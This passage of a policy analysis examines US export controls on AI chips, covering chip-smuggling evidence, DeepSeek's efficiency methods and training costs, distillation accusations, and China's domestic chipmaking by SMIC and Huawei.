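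Outside checks have been limited. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, had confirmed his results. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to a Vietnamese account, Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code in mid-November lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

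DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much weaker. He estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, but considered anything from 250 to 4,500 possible. He estimated about 12,000 chips for the five largest runs together. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 30,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The study is therefore compatible with either a large or a fairly small smuggling trade.

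The study also doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. The companies could have rented them abroad, which was still lawful when they trained these models. One project in Malaysia was to give ByteDance the use of 36,000 chips, three times DePue's estimate for all five runs.

DePue's findings make it likely that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, as the American official said, but they provide no evidence for the official's claim about a cluster in Inner Mongolia. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions B300s found on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company. That is better evidence that some Blackwell chips are in China, though it doesn't connect them with DeepSeek.

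Not all Chinese developers seem to use Blackwell. The models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper chips. A Hopper mark is little evidence of smuggling, because the H100 leaves the same pattern as the H800, which was once legal to sell to China. DePue found no recognisable mark in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the mark, as the official predicted, or may have prepared that model differently.

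### What location checks could change

CNAS proposed that chip designers add software that would let owners abroad prove their chips aren't in China. BIS could then require periodic proof as a condition of its export licences. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further and make the Commerce Department require controlled chips to have a way to check their location. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

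One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a request from a server in a known place. The chip signs its response with a secret code. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond in the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between server and chip. A smuggler could delay the response but couldn't make it arrive sooner. If a server in Singapore gets a response in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A response from a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

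Regular checks would most disrupt the method smugglers allegedly used to supply DeepSeek, because a chip that passed inspection in one country would fail its next check after moving to China. They could also have shown how many of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were still in Southeast Asia. BIS could count the new chips that failed to report, so analysts could rely less on detection rates borrowed from tax evasion.

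The checks would do less about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the software. A smuggler might also extract the secret code from a chip or disconnect it. If the chip were disconnected, BIS would know that it had stopped responding, but not whether it was broken, in storage or in China. A location check also would not stop a smuggled chip from working. A remote off switch could disable it, but Nvidia opposes building one into its chips because attackers might find and use it.

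BIS would still need investigators to trace a missing chip back to the company that sold it. CNAS also recommended that exporters notify BIS when controlled chips change owners, and that the government pay rewards to people who report smuggling. CNAS urged Congress to approve the White House's request to raise BIS's annual budget by 64 per cent, to $313 million.

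## Whether efficiency can replace chips: DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Chinese companies can also respond to a shortage of chips by using the ones they have more efficiently. DeepSeek made this the best-known objection to the controls by releasing V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. It reported that V3's final training run cost less than $6 million and used 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent after R1 came out, apparently because investors thought that good AI would now need fewer chips.

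DeepSeek described V3 and R1 in unusual detail, so outsiders can see where most of the savings came from and how many of them were due to the export controls.

### How V3 saved computing power

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. DeepSeek's V3 is instead a mixture of experts, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, plus one more that is always used. For each token, a small calculation scores the 256 experts in a layer and selects the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

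The model can store what it learns in all its parameters, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters needs 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many, yet V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests.

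A mixture of experts wastes chips if the model keeps using the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others are mostly idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score and lowered the bonus when that expert was overloaded.

DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the record of earlier tokens that a chip has to keep during a conversation. This record takes up 70 kilobytes per token in V3, compared with 516 in the large Llama model. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 7 gigabytes instead of 52. Since an H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, the saving lets the same chips serve more users at once.

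Most of V3's training used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the theoretical speed and halves the memory each number takes up. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, so one unusually large number can cause the software to round nearby small ones to zero. DeepSeek limited the rounding errors by scaling numbers in small groups and regularly moving running totals to more precise arithmetic. In trial runs, the model's error stayed within 0.25 per cent of its error with 16-bit numbers.

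The H800's slow links were a separate problem because DeepSeek spread V3's experts across 64 chips in eight servers, and each token's data had to travel to the chosen experts and back. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of text while the data for another are in transit, which hid nearly all the delay. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, to reduce traffic between servers. But moving data still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or 15 per cent.

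| Method | What it saves | Would it pay on an unrestricted H100? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic, in training and inference | Yes |
| Compressed record of earlier tokens | Memory, mainly in inference | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory in training | Yes, the H100 has the same 8-bit speed |
| Calculating while data travel | Waiting time | Yes, though faster links leave less waiting to hide |
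| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Yes, the H100's network between servers is no faster |
| Not splitting single layers across chips in training | Traffic on the links that Nvidia had slowed | Much less |

Only the last method in the table was mainly a response to the controls. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided splitting layers across chips because the H800's slower links made splitting inefficient. The mixture of experts, which saved the most, is older than the controls. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces its use in language models to Google's GShard translation system in 2020, and notes that the French company Mistral used it in January 2024. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek work harder on all of these methods, but any company that pays for chips has reason to use them efficiently.

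The controls may have affected V3's size more than its design. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. They don't say which policies. With eight times as many H800s, DeepSeek could have put eight times as much compute into a run of the same length.

### What the $5.6 million covers

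DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying the hours its chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (teaching it to follow instructions) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

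Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used more chips than it admitted. The published figures allow a rough check. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so pre-training V3 took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each H800, or 35 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers and about 17 per cent on 8-bit ones. A competent team can reach that speed, so the claim is plausible without hidden chips. But the check relies on DeepSeek's count of training tokens. As Amodei pointed out, anyone can verify the size of a published model but not how much text its developer trained it on.

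The $5.6 million is the cost of one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. That work could be expensive. To test 8-bit training, for example, DeepSeek trained a model similar to its earlier V2, with 21 billion active parameters, on about a trillion tokens. It did this twice, once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit, to compare the results. By the same formula, each run took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 4 per cent of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek had no serious failures in V3's final run, but any failed experiments beforehand would add to the total cost.

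The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips worth about $1 billion. At that price, about $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $41 million. If all 50,000 chips had been as fast as an H800, they could have done all of V3's training in 56 hours. Some were reportedly slower H20s, but V3's final run would still have used only a small part of the company's computing power.

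Commentators compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend, but the first figure covers a single training run and the second covers a whole business. Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model he considered better than V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. Comparing one training run with another, V3 was several times cheaper, rather than hundreds of times cheaper as the commentators' figures implied.

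### R1: learning from right and wrong answers

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of such a model, o1, in September 2024, but hid the working from users. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how to produce similar behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

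DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. It gave the pre-trained V3 questions whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems and coding tasks. For each question:

1. The model wrote 16 answers.
2. A program rewarded those that were correct and set out their working in the required format.
3. DeepSeek's software scored each answer against the rest of the group: (its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
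4. Training then adjusted the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If 12 are correct, each correct answer scores only +0.6, so the model learns most from rare successes on hard questions.

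The usual method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how good each answer will be. DeepSeek instead compared the answers with one another, which saved the memory and computing power that the second model would have needed.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 512 answers each, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to check its work and try different approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate at this stage. However, R1-Zero was built on V3, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data already contained a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including worked reasoning.

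R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained V3, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct answers with their reasoning. DeepSeek then trained V3 again on these answers and 200,000 other samples, such as writing and translation, and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition.

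DeepSeek published R1's cost separately, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The work took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours, R1's own reinforcement learning for 41,000 and the preparation of training examples for 5,000. The $294,000 is about 5 per cent of V3's cost, but R1 is built on V3, and the two together cost about $5.9 million. This total again leaves out earlier experiments.

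Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 as a piece of engineering. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so a company could make huge gains by spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000. He expected such easy gains to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. If he was right, R1 came out when a shortage of chips mattered unusually little.

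But reinforcement learning also changes which chips are useful. The model has to generate millions of long answers, and Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck. The H20 is well suited to generating answers, so as developers shift effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a rule based only on arithmetic speed restricts less of the work of improving a model.

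### The argument that efficiency defeats denial

DeepSeek's results gave new support to an argument that applies to any control on chips:

1. The United States restricts chips in order to withhold capabilities, such as designing weapons or finding flaws in software.
2. The computing power needed for any given capability falls every year, as developers find better methods.
3. Methods spread through papers, code and people who change jobs, and customs officers can't stop them.
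4. A country with a limited stock of chips will therefore reach any given capability in time.

Conclusion: controls on chips can delay a capability but can't deny it.

Suppose a model takes ten times as much computing power as a rival can assemble. If better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated, the rival can train an equally good model after

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

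without getting a single new chip. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would need about 4.2 years.

This is a strong argument against denial in the strict sense, but it holds only if the rival keeps up with the best methods, which also takes chips. DeepSeek had to test its ideas on smaller models before relying on them in V3, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer such tests. It can copy published methods, but then it depends on others to publish them.

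The argument that efficiency can replace chips also concerns a fixed level of capability, while the leading companies keep building more capable models. Defenders of the controls mainly make this point in reply, though Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's savings were unusual.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching the leading American models of early to mid-2024 should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the end of that year. He judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again. V3 could therefore have cost about an eighth as much as they did without beating the trend.

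Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with the few tens of millions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best". But he gave no exact cost for Sonnet, and both the fourfold trend and the factor of two were his own estimates, made in assessing a competitor's work. In 2020 his team had measured the gain from better algorithms alone at only 1.68 times a year. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend.

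Figures from before V3 support the faster rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collected examples of falling training costs, which reflect both better methods and cheaper chips. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to have matched OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a reduction by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Neither example closely matches V3, and Mosaic was advertising its own service, but they suggest that a three- or fourfold fall each year is normal.

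If V3 was on the trend, it should not have changed anyone's view of the controls much. The people who designed the controls could have expected that somebody would soon train a model like V3 for a few million dollars. The new development was that a Chinese company did it first.

### Who gains from better methods

The difference in openness favours the American side. DeepSeek published its methods and much of its code, so American companies can use them, but those companies reveal much less about their own. Pilz and colleagues observed that in 2019 OpenAI explained in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing about GPT-4. Better methods found by the leading American companies therefore reach China late, through leaks, departing employees or independent discovery.

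Methods that make up for a particular handicap mainly help developers that have it. DeepSeek recovered some of the performance that the controls had taken away by avoiding traffic between chips, but a company with H100s would gain little from this because their faster links can easily carry that traffic. This part of DeepSeek's work therefore narrowed the gap between restricted and unrestricted developers, but only slightly, because the H800's handicap was mild.

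Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of methods that help all developers equally. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. The same improvement produces both effects, and a developer with more money for computing power keeps its lead while the others advance.

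The numbers that Amodei used to explain scaling make this concrete. He supposed that a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. On that scale, a fourfold improvement in efficiency adds

20 × log10(4) ≈ 12 points

for every developer. If this happens each year and neither developer changes its budget, the results are:

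| Years from the start | Developer spending $10 million | Developer spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1 | 52 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 2 | 64 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 3 | 76 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 4 | 88 per cent | 100 per cent |

The smaller developer reaches 60 per cent after about 20 months, so the larger one cannot deny it that level for long. But the gap stays at 20 points until the larger developer solves nearly all the tasks. In practice, the larger developer also tends to raise its budget. If it spent $1 billion instead of $100 million, it would gain another 20 points at once, and a rival without access to more chips could not match that gain.

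The value of the lead depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues note that many tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds little. If a moderately good model can reliably recognise vehicles in photographs, a military using it for that task loses nothing when an opponent has a much better one. But in direct contests, a small advantage can decide the result. They suggest, for instance, that defenders with stronger models may find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not quickly find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design.

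Efficiency thus defeats chip controls most easily where a fixed level of capability is enough. It does less to help a restricted country overtake the leader. The model assumes that every developer gets new methods at the same time, and its curves are only illustrative, so it can't show how large the lead will be. Chinese companies might also find better methods and stop publishing them, and American companies would then lose the advantage they now get from Chinese openness.

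### Distillation: borrowing another company's compute

A developer can also benefit from computing power that somebody else has already used, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek distilled reasoning from a model in the R1 series into the finished version of V3, and used R1 to train several smaller models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

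Distillation can achieve a lot with little text. The 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion, or 0.03 per cent of V3's pre-training data. A company that collected as many good answers from an American model could skip much of the trial and error that reasoning models go through to learn to produce them. It would still need a strong pre-trained model to train on those answers, and pre-training took about 91 per cent of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together.

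DeepSeek has only partly addressed the accusation. It wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it acknowledged that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. That statement covers only pre-training. DeepSeek says it used its own models and human annotators to produce R1's worked examples, but it hasn't released the data outsiders would need to check this.

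The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediaries that disguised where the queries came from, and had written code to collect the answers automatically. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, Kratsios, the White House science director, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

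Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and patterns of use. Some of the queries it linked to DeepSeek were requests for Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which a developer would want for training a reasoning model. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, and neither published the underlying records. The three Chinese companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims, and the Chinese government rejected the White House's accusation.

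Even if the figures are right, the companies probably depended on these exchanges to very different degrees. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of samples it used for R1, too few to explain its success by themselves. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax are about 16 times the number of R1 samples and could have significantly improved its models. However, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them, because a few thousand well-chosen answers may teach it more than a million ordinary ones.

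In January 2025, Amodei took no position on reports of distillation. A year later, his company, Anthropic, argued that distillation strengthened the case for chip controls because a developer needs advanced chips to do it on a large scale. That is true of training the student model and serving it to users. But each answer from an American model also gives a Chinese developer some benefit from American chips it could not buy, and export controls don't prevent that. American companies have to prevent it themselves by checking their customers and watching for unusual use, and they can't shut out every disguised customer without inconveniencing honest ones.

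Distillation works best for catching up. A student model can learn from a teacher model only after the teacher exists, and it usually falls somewhat short of the teacher, at least until it improves through its own reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore weakens a policy of denying AI capability to a rival more than a policy of staying ahead of that rival.

### DeepSeek V4: more efficiency and more compute

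DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate their pre-training compute with the formula used for V3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
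| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek's V4 models show both of the effects that Pilz and colleagues described. V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its pre-trained version beat that of V3.2, the last of the V3 line, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek could have stopped there and saved chips, but it also trained V4-Pro with three times V3's compute and got a better model. Amodei had predicted that companies would use efficiency gains this way.

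Efficiency doesn't explain all of the progress, since DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Blackwell chips. DeepSeek itself reported that V4-Pro still fell slightly short of the best American models on reasoning.

The largest savings are in inference on very long texts. At a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic that V3.2 needs for each new token, and a tenth of the memory to store its record of earlier tokens. If V3.2 uses about as much memory per token as V3, that record would shrink from about 70 gigabytes, nearly all the memory on an H800, to about 7. The savings matter most for programs that work through large collections of documents or carry out long tasks by themselves.

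For short questions, however, V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3. The record of earlier tokens is small, and V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters require about a third more arithmetic per token than V3's 37 billion. V4-Flash, with 13 billion, needs much less than either.

DeepSeek was still short of chips when it released V4. It told customers that a lack of high-end computing power severely limited how much V4-Pro service it could offer, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new systems became available in large numbers later in the year.

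## Whether China can make its own chips

Huawei can deliver the systems that DeepSeek is waiting for only if Chinese companies can replace suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. An AI chip needs a processor with very fine circuits, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data, a package that joins the two, and software that programmers can work with. Memory is now the scarcest of these in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It estimates that the 2026 chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much compute as the chips Nvidia makes that year.

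### Printing fine circuits with older machines

SMIC makes Huawei's processors with DUV machines because it can't buy EUV ones. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, so it can't print the most closely spaced lines of an advanced chip in a single exposure. For layers with such lines, SMIC splits the pattern between several masks, which act as stencils, and exposes the silicon wafer once through each. Every exposure must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. The repeated steps take up machine time, raise the cost of each wafer and create more chances for error.

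Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of technology and doesn't measure any part of the chip.) Large chips suffer most, because a single defect can ruin the whole piece of silicon, or die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

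yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 per cent, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 18 per cent of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in its Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent would work at 400 square millimetres, the size in the newer Ascend 950. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The 70 per cent yield is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect and are not estimates of SMIC's actual yields.

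SMIC is improving slowly. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The next process, N+4, should increase that density by about 20 per cent. Epoch AI places both between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations and expects SMIC to get no further before 2030. According to the Asia Society essay, SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of its yield. Those costs and yields would ruin an ordinary business, but Beijing subsidises SMIC.

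China may eventually build its own EUV machines. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a report that former ASML engineers have built one in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. Feith considers the EUV restrictions the clearest success of the controls, but a working Chinese machine would mean they had delayed China's access to the technology rather than prevented it. A prototype is still far from a machine that can run day and night in a factory, which Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have until after 2030.

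The controls on older equipment have been much looser. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how Chinese factories kept buying:

- ASML could still sell China a DUV machine, the NXT:1980, that is capable of 7-nanometre work. Some went to SMIC.
- Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late, or never. Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of machines.
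- Neither country controlled re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country.

Huawei bought almost no chip-making equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a more ambitious plan for 100,000 wafers a month within two years. The equipment controls have thus limited the fineness of SMIC's circuits much more than the number of wafers it can process.

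### Memory, the scarcest part

Tom's Hardware reports that about 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for several million Ascend chips a year, and SMIC has more than twice that capacity. Patel and colleagues therefore expected processors to stop being the main limit on production by the end of 2025. Huawei couldn't finish all the chips it had processors for because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

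An HBM maker stacks eight or more memory dies, makes thousands of tiny vertical connections through them and has to discard the stack if one layer fails. CXMT, China's largest memory company, is only a couple of years behind its foreign competitors in ordinary memory, but it has made little HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced it in volume. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, about seven times that of a year earlier. The boom may slow its move into HBM, because any wafer used for HBM can't be used for ordinary memory, which sells at record prices.

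SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, so little of the 2026 increase can go into Ascend chips finished that year.

The United States could have made CXMT's task harder by adding it to the Entity List when BIS restricted HBM in December 2024. BIS left the company off, though CXMT was China's best hope of making its own HBM. CXMT had expected to be listed and had bought years' worth of tools in advance.

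Huawei has also designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, which Huawei intends for reading a user's text, seems to use a slower, cheaper kind of memory that CXMT makes in quantity. The 950DT uses HBM because it is meant for generating answers, which needs faster memory.

Packaging is less of a problem, because companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But Huawei will depend on these companies more, because it plans to quadruple the speed of its chips from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028. Since the N+4 process adds only 20 per cent to transistor density, most of the gain must come from putting more silicon in each package. One faulty join in such a package can waste several good dies and their memory.

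### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

The table uses the American measure of total processing performance (TPP). The 950PR's TPP comes from its 8-bit speed and the others' from their 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 6,016 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 12,032 | 128 | 3.2 |
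| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 |

Huawei's 950PR is a third slower than its older 910C. McGuire took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC might have made most or all of the older chips. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, which is compatible with McGuire's. The 910C has about 1,330 square millimetres of processor silicon and the 950PR about 800, so total processing performance (TPP) per square millimetre rose slightly, from 9 to 10, compared with 19 for Nvidia's H100.

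Chips also differ in how much of their speed programmers can use. DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered 60 per cent of the H100's performance, though on paper it should deliver 76 per cent. Much of the shortfall probably comes from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN is about twelve years younger, and developers complain that it crashes often and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their code to CANN. It also sent a team to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

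Software may be the easiest part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia to close, because better code needs no new factory. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the program that ran a model on the same Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip. Nvidia's software improved because the best AI laboratories used it, found its faults and reported them. The best technical argument that the controls help Huawei is that Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same for Huawei's chip software, CANN, much of whose code Huawei has published.

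The extra cost of using Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's depends on the task. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. A company that mainly generates text might therefore pay little extra for Huawei's chips, if it could get them and its software worked well on them. The extra cost is much larger for training.

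### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs closely enough for them to work on one model, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 chips. Using the specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected, and B200s in the Nvidia rack, the two compare as follows:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | Ratio |
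|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 289,000 | 162,000 | 1.8 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Power rating of the AI chips (kilowatts) | 269 | 72 | 3.7 |

The Huawei system thus has more computing power and far more memory than Nvidia's, but needs about twice as much electricity for each operation. Nvidia connects the chips in a rack with copper wires, whereas Huawei spreads its chips over 16 racks and needs optical links between them. The modules that turn electrical signals into light add to the system's power use and fail more often than copper wires.

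The extra memory is useful for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. With more chips, each chip holds fewer experts, so it spends less time reading parameters. The messages between experts can also be very short, which suits Huawei's slower links.

Systems with more parts break down more often. If each chip, with its share of the network, failed once in five years on average, a group of 72 would have a failure about every 25 days, and a group of 384 about every five days. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips and would have a failure about every five hours. During training, a failure can force the whole group to restart from its last saved copy. McGuire adds that Ascend chips are known to be much less reliable than Nvidia's.

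In the SuperPoD, the distance between chips also begins to matter. Huawei arranges 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data for a distant chip has to share links with other traffic. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

China has plenty of electricity, so it can probably power large systems of linked chips, but its chip supply limits how many it can build. Under McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods by 2027, while Nvidia builds almost 300,000 racks.

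### What Chinese developers use the chips for

Some Chinese companies have trained complete models on Chinese hardware. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained that way, and iFlytek followed it with a reasoning model a year later. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that Zhipu told job applicants it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, which probably makes it 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest models. Its training shows that the chips and software work, but not that they can handle the largest training runs.

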